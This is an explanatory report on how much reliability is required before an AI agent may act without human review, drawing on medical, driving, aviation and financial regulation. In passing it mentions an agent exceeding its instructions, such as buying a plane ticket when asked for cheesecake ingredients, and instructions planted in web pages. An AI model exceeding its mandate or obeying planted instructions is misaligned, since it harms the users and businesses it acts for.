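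At the refund desk, the authorization might permit look-ups, require an employee's approval for refunds, and prohibit changes to bank details. Before letting the agent pay small refunds without approval, the shop would test it against a threshold chosen in advance. The person responsible for the agent and the person responsible for the risk would then both sign. The results would count only for the exact version tested, and a later change to the agent's authority would need new evidence and signatures.

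The World Economic Forum tells companies to set these thresholds according to risk, with help from employees who know the work, but suggests no success rate. One company could require 90% and another 99.9%, and both would be following the playbook. An auditor could still check whether each company had met its own threshold and who had approved the result. However, the playbook allows the evidence for promoting an agent to include business gains such as faster processing, and an owner under pressure to cut costs could let those gains make up for mediocre accuracy.

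Principle 10 of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which calls for graduated autonomy, doesn't specify how well an agent has to perform either. It leaves the companies that deploy agents to adjust oversight to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

Certification under a standard for AI agents, such as AIUC-1, could give buyers an outside check. But a certificate can show that a company has sound procedures without showing that its agent gets refunds right. A shop that wants to rely on one should ask which tasks the certifier tested, on how many cases, with which version of the agent, and what success rate the agent had to reach. If the answers don't include a success rate for tasks like refunds, the shop still has to run its own test.

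### What developers disclose about their agents

Without a promised success rate, a buyer could at least use published test results, but even extensive disclosure can leave them without the information they need. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, is an example. According to the AI Agent Index, which records what developers disclose, OpenAI reported tests for jailbreaks, factual errors, bias, hidden instructions in web pages, and dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. SecureBio independently tested the agent's biological abilities. OpenAI also measured how well the agent programmed and reproduced research papers.

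These tests help judge whether the agent is dangerous or good at technical work. But the evaluations in the entry don't include how often it buys the right item at the right price, which someone would want to know before letting it shop alone. (The entry refers readers to OpenAI's documentation for full benchmark results.) OpenAI instead limits the agent by type of task. A user has to take part in purchases and watch the agent during sensitive tasks.

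OpenAI also treated the agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. That precaution doesn't help a user judge whether to trust the agent with a credit card.

### Should developers publish a number?

Developers have several reasons to avoid committing to a universal success rate. Shavit and colleagues argue that a developer currently can't guarantee how a model will behave once other companies build on it. Real work includes rare situations that are hard to define or foresee, and the company deploying an agent often knows the work better than the developer does. xAI says it can't easily anticipate everything people will do with a general-purpose model.

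Errors also differ in cost. The shop's break-even rate is much higher for large refunds than for small ones, so a universal 95% threshold would make the shop review too many small refunds and too few large ones.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user asking an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buying an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deploying company could have required approval, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent. A developer that promised a success rate for purchases might be held responsible for choices that the other three made.

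These are good reasons not to set one number for every task, but they are less convincing as reasons to publish no numbers, because a developer can report a measured success rate without guaranteeing it. For example, it could state that one version handled 2,980 of 3,000 returns correctly, describe the returns and the grading rules, and give the lower confidence bound. A shop would still need to test the agent on its own orders and policies, but it could rule out an unsuitable agent before spending anything.

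Leaving all the testing to customers is also wasteful. If a thousand shops each spent $600 on a 299-case test, they would pay $600,000 in total, and none of them would learn from the others' results. A developer could run the tests they have in common once, with far more cases than any one shop could afford.

OpenAI has already published results by type of work for its own research agents. It measured these results itself and does not guarantee them to customers. But a shop owner with similar figures for refunds, exchanges and address changes would know which task to test first.

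## Where have regulators set a standard for unsupervised operation?

Regulators in a few fields have been more specific than AI developers about when a machine may act without a person checking each case. Their rules cover eye diagnosis, prescription renewals, driving, and safety equipment in aircraft and factories. Only the prescription system closely resembles a refund agent, but the other cases are useful because regulators had to decide how reliable the systems must be.

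### Eye disease

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. It determines only whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease and should see an eye specialist.

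Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but the trial had strong safeguards against bias in its favor. The company froze the software before the trial, and the sites' existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. A specialist reading center in Wisconsin made the diagnoses used to score the AI, using wider and better photographs than the AI received.

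The researchers discussed two goals with the FDA in advance. The system had to detect more than 85% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of people without it (specificity). A system that met both goals could still miss nearly 15% of people with the disease and falsely flag nearly 17.5% of those without it.

| | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
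| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 173 of 198 detected |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 556 of 621 cleared |

(The percentages differ slightly from the raw counts because of statistical adjustments.)

IDx-DR's sensitivity exceeded the goal, but the lower confidence bound did not, so the system would have failed on sensitivity under a rule like READY's, which uses the lower bound. The trial's formal test was easier to pass. In a worst-case analysis, the researchers counted 40 ungraded patients against the system, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%. They report that even this result would have ruled out the level of performance they had defined in advance as inferior, so that level can't have been higher than 76.7%.

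A miss rate of 15% would be intolerable for changes of bank details, but it is easier to accept in diabetic eye screening because patients should be examined again within a year and the system caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. The alternative is also poor, since fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, and in earlier studies ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. A false alarm means an unnecessary visit to a specialist, who would notice the mistake before starting treatment.

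The FDA restricted IDx-DR to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The system gives no result if the photographs aren't good enough, which happened with 33 of 852 patients in the trial. Ten of those 33 had the disease, so a clinic that treated "no result" as a negative result would miss them.

The result also depended on where and how the researchers tested the system. A nearly identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than the result in the clinics. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a later Dutch study in which sensitivity was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another. A required sensitivity of 85% therefore means little unless the regulator also specifies who decides which patients have the disease.

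The FDA has since cleared other autonomous systems for the same job, starting with EyeArt in 2020. EyeArt's maker reports 96% sensitivity and 88% specificity, according to *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*. Under guidance the FDA completed in December 2024, a maker can describe planned changes to its AI, and how it will test them, when it first applies. It can then make those changes without applying again. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for mistakes by contract, an arrangement the paper calls exceptional.

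### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying something closer to the refund desk's gradual approach. In January 2026, the state announced that an AI system from Doctronic would renew residents' prescriptions. Technically, neither state nor federal law allows this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signaled that it didn't plan to intervene. Doctronic therefore started without a trial like IDx-DR's, so the evidence has to come from the pilot itself.

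A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the old label or bottle. The system checks a national prescription database and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then either approves the renewal or sends the case to a doctor. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug or change a dose.

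The original terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The system therefore operates unsupervised after the first 250 patients, in the sense that no doctor has to approve a renewal first.

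The state later made the first stage stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the state has approved the move. Without this change, 250 easy renewals of allergy pills could have moved heart medicine to the next stage. Some of that problem may remain within groups, because the drug list in the agreement puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a powerful blood thinner. If the groups follow those classes, aspirin renewals could qualify apixaban for the next stage.

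The list has about 190 drugs. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants, and Doctronic left out injectable drugs as a precaution. Utah has since removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. All of these exclusions apply no matter how often the system agrees with doctors, although Doctronic hopes to add some injectables later.

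#### Different numbers for different pilots

The Doctronic agreement lists several rates to monitor, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no required value for any of them. Utah's later pilots do have required values. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives them for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, and, in its FAQ, for pilots in which an AI can start a treatment, such as Nolla Health's acne pilot.

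| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Agreement required to advance | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group | No value in the signed agreement | 1,000 patients, then 5% to 10% a month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Over 98% | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement, then monthly samples |
| New treatments, such as Nolla Health's | Every prescription, by two doctors | At least 95% over hundreds of cases, with no missed "hard stops" | Weekly, then at least 10% a month |

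A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that forces the system to hand over the case. The system must miss no hard stops as well as reach 95% agreement, because it could reach 95% and still make a dangerous error.

Legion's thresholds are high for samples of this size. To exceed 98% agreement on 250 requests, the AI can have at most four disagreements. With four, we could be 95% confident only that the true agreement rate is at least about 96%. Even with none, that lower bound would be 98.8%. The thousand later cases provide much better evidence, but the AI is already sending renewals straight to pharmacies by then.

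#### How often doctors agreed

At launch, Doctronic claimed that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026). The company's proposal to the state shows that this figure came from 500 urgent-care visits, not renewals. The AI's treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2% of those visits, but its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81%.

The first results on actual renewals were lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system sent the other 28% to a doctor, who agreed with the referral 69% of the time and otherwise found the system too cautious. Overall, the doctors agreed with about 85% of its decisions.

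Doctronic also reported that 97% of recommendations were appropriate, counting a recommendation as appropriate if either the first or a second doctor approved it. Only the cases that the first doctor questioned went to a second, so this procedure could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer check would also send a random sample of approved renewals to a second doctor, who could catch any that the first doctor wrongly approved.

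Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's 98% requirement. But disagreement doesn't always mean the AI was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, if a doctor and an AI are each right 95% of the time and err independently, they agree in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. An agreement rate near 91% could also come from a perfect AI and fallible doctors, or the reverse. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, most doctors might also fail a 98% threshold.

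The early safety record is reassuring but limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that after about three months, nobody had reported a serious incident, and Doctronic had rated every disagreement as minor-to-moderate risk or lower. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. A doctor had to authorize every request during this period, so this record reflects the doctors' work as well as the AI's. Doctronic's doctors supplied the agreement data, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

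#### The medical board's objection

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first stage, but the dispute is mainly about later stages. The American College of Physicians objects to any renewal without a doctor's review at the time, because a refill request can lead someone to notice that a patient's condition is worsening. A patient who feels fine may need a blood test before it is safe to continue, and an AI that relies on the patient's own account may not find this out.

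Seven months into the program, Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors were still reviewing every case. The slow progress suggests the stages are a real restraint. However, one of Doctronic's founders said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, since doctors had found it overly cautious. The earlier agreement rate might not apply to the tuned version.

Utah nevertheless extended the approach in October 2026, when it announced three more clinical pilots. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the pilots start with review by licensed clinicians, which is then relaxed in phases.

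### Automated driving

Nobody can review each of a self-driving car's decisions before the car acts on it, so regulators approve the car for an operational design domain, such as motorways in dry weather below a certain speed, and require it to drive safely within those conditions.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for their use to make roads safer overall. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. British courts already judge careless driving against the standard of a competent and careful driver.

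The Act does not specify an accident rate, and one would be hard to test. British roads have roughly one death per 200 million vehicle miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than that, and the rate for careful drivers is presumably lower. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so the comparison with careful drivers has had little practical testing.

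UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers a much narrower task, keeping a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised it to 130 km/h. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but has to take over when the car signals. If they don't respond, the car brings itself to a stop.

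In such a restricted setting, the regulation can specify which crashes the car must avoid. Suppose a slower vehicle cuts in ahead, in full view of the system. In the original regulation, the car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision, in seconds, is greater than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the difference in speed in meters per second. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² just prevents a crash, and the second allows 0.35 seconds for the system to react. If the difference is 10 meters per second (36 km/h), the threshold is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 meters. A tester can stage this situation on a track and see whether the car passes.

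No comparable formula exists for a city street, where a child might run out from behind a van or a police officer might wave the car through a red light. UN experts have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving. It would require a manufacturer to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its system is safe enough. Authorities would also audit the company, test the vehicle and monitor it in use.

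### Aircraft and industrial safety systems

Aviation and industrial safety have the strictest numerical standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts possible failures of an airliner's systems by their worst consequences and requires the more serious ones to be rarer.

| Severity | Typical consequence | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
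| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The targets are stricter for more severe failures so that the worst ones don't account for most of the total harm. If failures that kill 200 people were as common as failures that injure two, the fatal ones would account for nearly all the expected harm.

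Engineers derived the figure of one in a billion from the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems. New designs were supposed to do no worse, so they were allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. Assuming that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, engineers gave each a hundredth of that allowance, or one per billion hours. Rabanser and colleagues describe the FAA's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but it applies to each kind of failure separately. An aircraft with 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, all at the limit, would have one catastrophe every 10 million hours.

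IEC 61508 also ties its targets to risk. It is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on the probability that it fails when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, the level depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

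| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Rabanser and colleagues state that SIL 4 requires a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, but neither SIL 4 limit matches that figure. The limit is 10⁻⁴ for a rarely used system, ten times looser than they report, and 10⁻⁸ per hour for one in continuous use. A limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour would meet only SIL 1.

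To choose a level, engineers compare how often the danger arises with how often they can tolerate an accident. Suppose a reactor's pressure gets dangerously high once in ten years, and the plant's operators can accept one explosion in 50,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, which is in the range for SIL 3. The shop owner could do the same calculation for changes to bank details. If customers request 1,200 changes a year and the owner can accept one wrong change in ten years, the agent may make at most one error in 12,000 changes.

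Aircraft engineers show that a failure is rare enough by calculating its probability from the failure rates of parts, rather than by flying a plane for three billion hours. They use backups to lower that probability. If two independent components each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The FAA also doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, whatever its calculated probability.

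This reasoning works poorly for software, because two copies of a faulty program make the same mistake at the same time. Aviation authorities therefore require a more rigorous development process as the possible consequences get worse, with tests that trace the program back to its written requirements, rather than asking for a failure probability for software errors. IEC 61508 likewise sets rules for how developers write and check software. So it would be misleading to cite aviation as proof that an AI model could meet a target of one in a billion. Two copies of a language model may share the same blind spots, and nobody can trace a model's billions of parameters to written requirements.

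### Fixed numbers, human parity and staged release

The FDA's goals for IDx-DR and the FAA's probabilities are fixed numbers, so everyone knows in advance what the system has to achieve, and an outsider can check the result. But a fixed number is useful only if there are good reasons for choosing it. The 85% goal makes sense for annual screening, because the next year's test can catch a patient who was missed, but not for a test that patients take once in their lives.

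Britain's Act uses parity with humans, which is easier to justify to the public because a machine that is as safe as a careful person doesn't seem to add risk. It also avoids holding machines to a standard that people don't meet. The difficulty is choosing which people to compare the machine with, since beating ophthalmologists who detect 33% of cases is much easier than beating those who detect 73%. An agent can also do more harm than a person with the same error rate, because a person who misunderstands the returns policy gets some refunds wrong, while an agent might repeat the mistake for every customer until somebody notices.

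Utah uses staged release, in which a system starts under full review and is given more autonomy as evidence accumulates. This suits tasks that have no good test set, because the evidence comes from real patients' prescriptions, but it exposes some of those patients to the risk of the experiment. The regulator also needs a standard for moving to the next stage. The Doctronic agreement had stages but no required agreement rates, so officials had to judge the results after seeing them. Legion's agreement combines all three approaches, with stages, a fixed numerical standard for each, and doctors' decisions as the measure of success.

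Legion's combination is the most practical model for the refund desk, with one change. The owner should measure success by carefully checking a sample of the agent's decisions against the returns policy, instead of comparing them with what a busy employee decided. Otherwise the agent would score well by copying the employee's mistakes.

### Why a general-purpose agent is harder to certify

IDx-DR does one narrow task with an agreed correct answer, and it works in known conditions, with the same kind of photograph and patient as in the trial. The lane-keeping rule has similar advantages, since testers can reproduce a car cutting in and see whether the two vehicles touch. Prescription renewal is also a narrow task, with a fixed list of drugs, but doctors often disagree about the correct answer. This may be why Utah has relied on agreement rates and stages.

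A general-purpose agent can lack all three. It might book a flight, rewrite a contract and delete old files on the same day, so a single success rate would depend mostly on which tasks the tester chose. Competent people often disagree about whether a contract is well written, as Utah's doctors did about renewals. The agent's working conditions also vary far more than retinas do, because websites change and strangers can plant instructions in the pages it reads. A developer may replace the model several times a year, whereas Abràmoff and colleagues tested a frozen system.

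A company can make up for much of what is missing by narrowing the agent's job. "Refunds of up to $30 on domestic orders" is nearly as specific as "more than mild retinopathy", and the returns policy determines the correct answer in most cases. A regulator could set a numerical standard for a job like that, even if the same model could also write contracts. But the standard would apply only if the agent couldn't do anything else. IDx-DR cannot renew a prescription, whereas a refund agent with access to customer files might change someone's bank details unless other software stops it.

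## What do regulators ask of general-purpose agents?

Regulators can set a required success rate for a narrow job, such as screening photographs for one eye disease. For agents that can do many jobs, most laws and official guidance let the company choose the rate. They instead cover who sets the agent's limits, who monitors it and what records the company keeps. A few statutes also reserve particular decisions for people.

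### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers most industries. It has no separate category for agents, so the rules for an agent depend on what people use it for. The strictest rules apply to high-risk uses, which Annex III lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A separate category covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

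The EU AI Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use, but not handling refunds. A general-purpose agent that handles refunds can start filtering applications as soon as someone gives it a new instruction. Under the Act, an employer that makes an ordinary office agent filter applications can become the agent's legal "provider", with duties that would otherwise fall on the developer.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Nobody generally has to approve each decision, so even a high-risk agent may take unsupervised actions if the oversight suits the risk. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, where two people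 must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. The provider has to declare the level in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. The Act therefore requires something like a reliability threshold, but the provider chooses it.

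Suppose a provider declares that its agent sorts 95% of job applications correctly. An employer would learn roughly how often the agent errs, but not how many applications it was tested on, since 57 correct out of 60 and 5,700 out of 6,000 both give 95%. Market regulators can find out more because the provider's technical file must describe the test data and methods and include signed, dated test reports. An inspector could use those reports to calculate the lower confidence bound on the agent's accuracy and ask why the provider considered it good enough.

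Providers can also show that they comply by following a harmonized European standard, and such a standard could eventually make "appropriate" more precise. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What counts as human involvement under the GDPR

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts some of the same decisions. Its Article 22, which has applied since 2018, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. A decision about a $20 refund would almost certainly be too minor to qualify.

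A company may still automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A lender that qualifies for the contract exception can therefore let an agent refuse loans without human review, as long as an employee reconsiders a refusal when the applicant asks. This doesn't protect an applicant who doesn't realize the refusal was a mistake.

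Companies can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who approves everything. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. If employees routinely apply the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

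Two rulings from 2023 show how courts decide whether a decision counts as automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had shut down after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it hadn't shown their role was more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold scores to lenders. The court held that the agency's calculation of a score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it in deciding whether to grant a loan.

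The SCHUFA ruling matters for companies whose agents make recommendations but don't act on them. Suppose an agent ranks 500 job applicants and a manager interviews the top ten without looking at the rest. The agent has arguably rejected the other 490, even though it has no formal power to do so. To show otherwise, the employer would need records of what the manager saw, how long the review took and how often the manager changed the ranking. Article 22 has no exception for accurate systems, so a high success rate wouldn't help the employer.

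Britain inherited Article 22 but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they provide safeguards similar to those above, though tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Under the Act, a decision counts as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

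### Decisions that US states reserve for people

Some American states bar AI from making specific decisions on its own. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so. The law doesn't stop insurers from approving care automatically, so it restricts errors that hurt patients but not mistaken approvals, which the insurer pays for. (Anthropic's usage policy makes a similar exception for decisions wholly in a person's favor.) Insurers must also periodically review their tools' performance and let the state inspect the tools, but the law doesn't set a minimum success rate.

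An Illinois law passed in August 2025 lets licensed therapists use AI for tasks such as scheduling, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. A therapist must review and approve any treatment plan the AI drafts. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. In 2026, California took up the use of AI in firing decisions, a year after its governor vetoed a similar bill.

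These domains are fully restricted, since no test result can lift the ban. They are also narrow. An agent that may not deny a claim for surgery could still lose the claim or send it to the wrong department, and the patient would wait as long as if the claim had been denied.

### The Financial Stability Board's draft and final guidance

Banks have received the most detailed official advice on agents, though much of it isn't binding. In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed 12 practices for financial firms in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It offered them as a "menu" and expressly not as an international standard. The law firm Skadden nevertheless expects them to influence how supervisors work (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

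In the draft, firms set thresholds for several aspects of performance, including accuracy, robustness and stability over time. The thresholds divide results into those that are acceptable, those that need investigation and those that indicate a serious problem. The FSB prefers firms to set the thresholds before seeing results, but acknowledges that this may be harder for agents. A tester has to judge whether an agent took appropriate steps as well as whether it reached its goal.

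One of the draft's case studies suggests that a firm might use its existing system's performance as the threshold instead of choosing a number. A large bank compared a new machine-learning model for its trading business with the simpler model already in use. The bank postponed the new model because it didn't consistently do better and its training data didn't represent the data it would be used on. A shop could likewise require a refund agent to do better than the shop's existing process on the same returns.

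For agents that move money, the draft suggests "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value", which each firm chooses for itself. A firm could also deny the agent direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out each payment. The draft also proposes triggers, based partly on performance, for supervising an agent more or less closely. The firm would decide what performance justified a change.

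The FSB published the final version on October 15. It strengthened its advice on agents after feedback on the draft and growing interest from financial firms, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. The FSB now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and says more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. The factors for deciding how much oversight to apply seem unchanged from the draft. Infocom, a Greek publication, lists the same five: materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and how well people can explain the system's behavior.

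A trigger based on risk can catch actions that a trigger based on value misses. If a bank requires approval for payments of £1,000 or more, an agent could make ten payments of £999 without approval. It could also change a supplier's bank details, which moves no money. A risk-based trigger might cover a new payee, an unusual series of payments or a change of details. Risk-based triggers are harder to audit, because what counts as "unusual" depends on the bank's definition, whereas an auditor can check a £1,000 limit in minutes.

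#### Why the "synthetic employees" went

In the final version, the FSB dropped the draft's suggestion to adapt human resources procedures to agents "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". Instead, the FSB says firms should recognize that agents "do not reason like humans", as quoted by CNA, and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they get new tools or prompts.

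The comparison with employees is useful as a reminder that a bank should give each agent an identity, limited access and a responsible manager, and the draft recommended similar controls elsewhere. But it is a poor guide to reliability. A clerk who has handled refunds well for two years will probably continue to, and can probably be trusted with exchanges, whereas an agent with the same record might get a new model overnight, and its success with refunds may be little evidence of how well it handles exchanges.

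### Britain's Financial Conduct Authority

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on existing rules to regulate firms' use of AI. Its chief executive told a parliamentary committee on October 13 that it wasn't asking for new powers, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Six days later, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice from firms' testing. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says that the examples create no new regulatory expectations and that each firm should judge what is proportionate. It also says the FCA will probably demand more as firms give AI greater autonomy.

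The guidance calls for escalation triggers, human oversight and personally accountable senior managers. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA criticized firms that automated customer journeys without enough testing, added governance only after deployment, or failed to adapt their monitoring when their systems changed. For agents, the FCA wants "continuous, conditional assurance", so a single test before launch won't be enough.

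In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to The Paypers, the main demand is that regulated firms must show they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks this creates, and what controls they need in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the agent.

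A technology company may need authorization too if its agent arranges loans, gives financial advice or provides payment services. A developer whose agent only explains how mortgages work could therefore need authorization once it adds a button to apply for one. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether they should accept payments that a customer's agent instructs, and who would be liable if one went wrong. The DRCF (2026), a forum through which the FCA works with Britain's competition, data protection and communications regulators, published a joint letter to ministers that month setting out the four regulators' expectations for personal AI agents.

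British financial firms seem to use agents widely, but so far mostly without letting them act alone. The Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The firms that took part may not be typical.

The FCA could eventually learn much more about failures, because firms' incident reports will have to cover significant AI failures and near-misses, such as a wrong transfer that an employee stops in time. A firm that counted only losses would not record near-misses, since the customer loses no money.

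### Singapore and the United States

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) also tells financial firms to match their controls to the risk. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB, describes a companion framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. The framework gives more detailed guidance on how to authorize and record an agent's actions and when to escalate them to a person.

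In January 2026, Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for AI agents in every industry. It advises companies to limit each agent's tools and data, to require human approval at important points such as irreversible actions, and to check whether that approval works. It also recommends testing whether agents complete their tasks, follow policies and use tools correctly, but it doesn't specify a minimum success rate.

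In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary standards. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework tells organizations to determine and document how much risk they will tolerate, but does not prescribe an amount. In February 2026, NIST started an initiative on standards for agents, with work on security and on how an agent proves its identity and authority. Those standards could help a bank establish that an agent really acts for a customer, but the bank would still need to decide how often the agent may be wrong.

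### What binds, and what a supervisor could ask to see

| Instrument | Is it binding? | Who sets the limit? | Evidence a supervisor could seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider sets the accuracy threshold; the law requires oversight | Test reports, declared accuracy, logs, oversight design |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | The law | Proof that reviewers had real influence |
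| California and Illinois laws on care and therapy | Yes | The law | Proof that a licensed person made or approved the decision |
| FSB practices | No | The firm | National supervisors could ask for thresholds, triggers and audit trails |
| FCA statements | The underlying rules bind; the October guidance adds none | The firm, within those rules | Named managers, controls, tests, incident reports |
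| MAS guidelines | Not as law, but MAS can weigh compliance | The firm | Risk assessments and proof of suitable controls |
| Singapore's framework for agents | No | The company | None under the framework itself |
| NIST framework | No, unless a contract or another rule adopts it | The organization | None under the framework itself |

None of the eight sets a general success rate above which an agent may act alone. Where the law itself sets the limit, the limit depends on the type of decision and applies even to agents with an excellent record.

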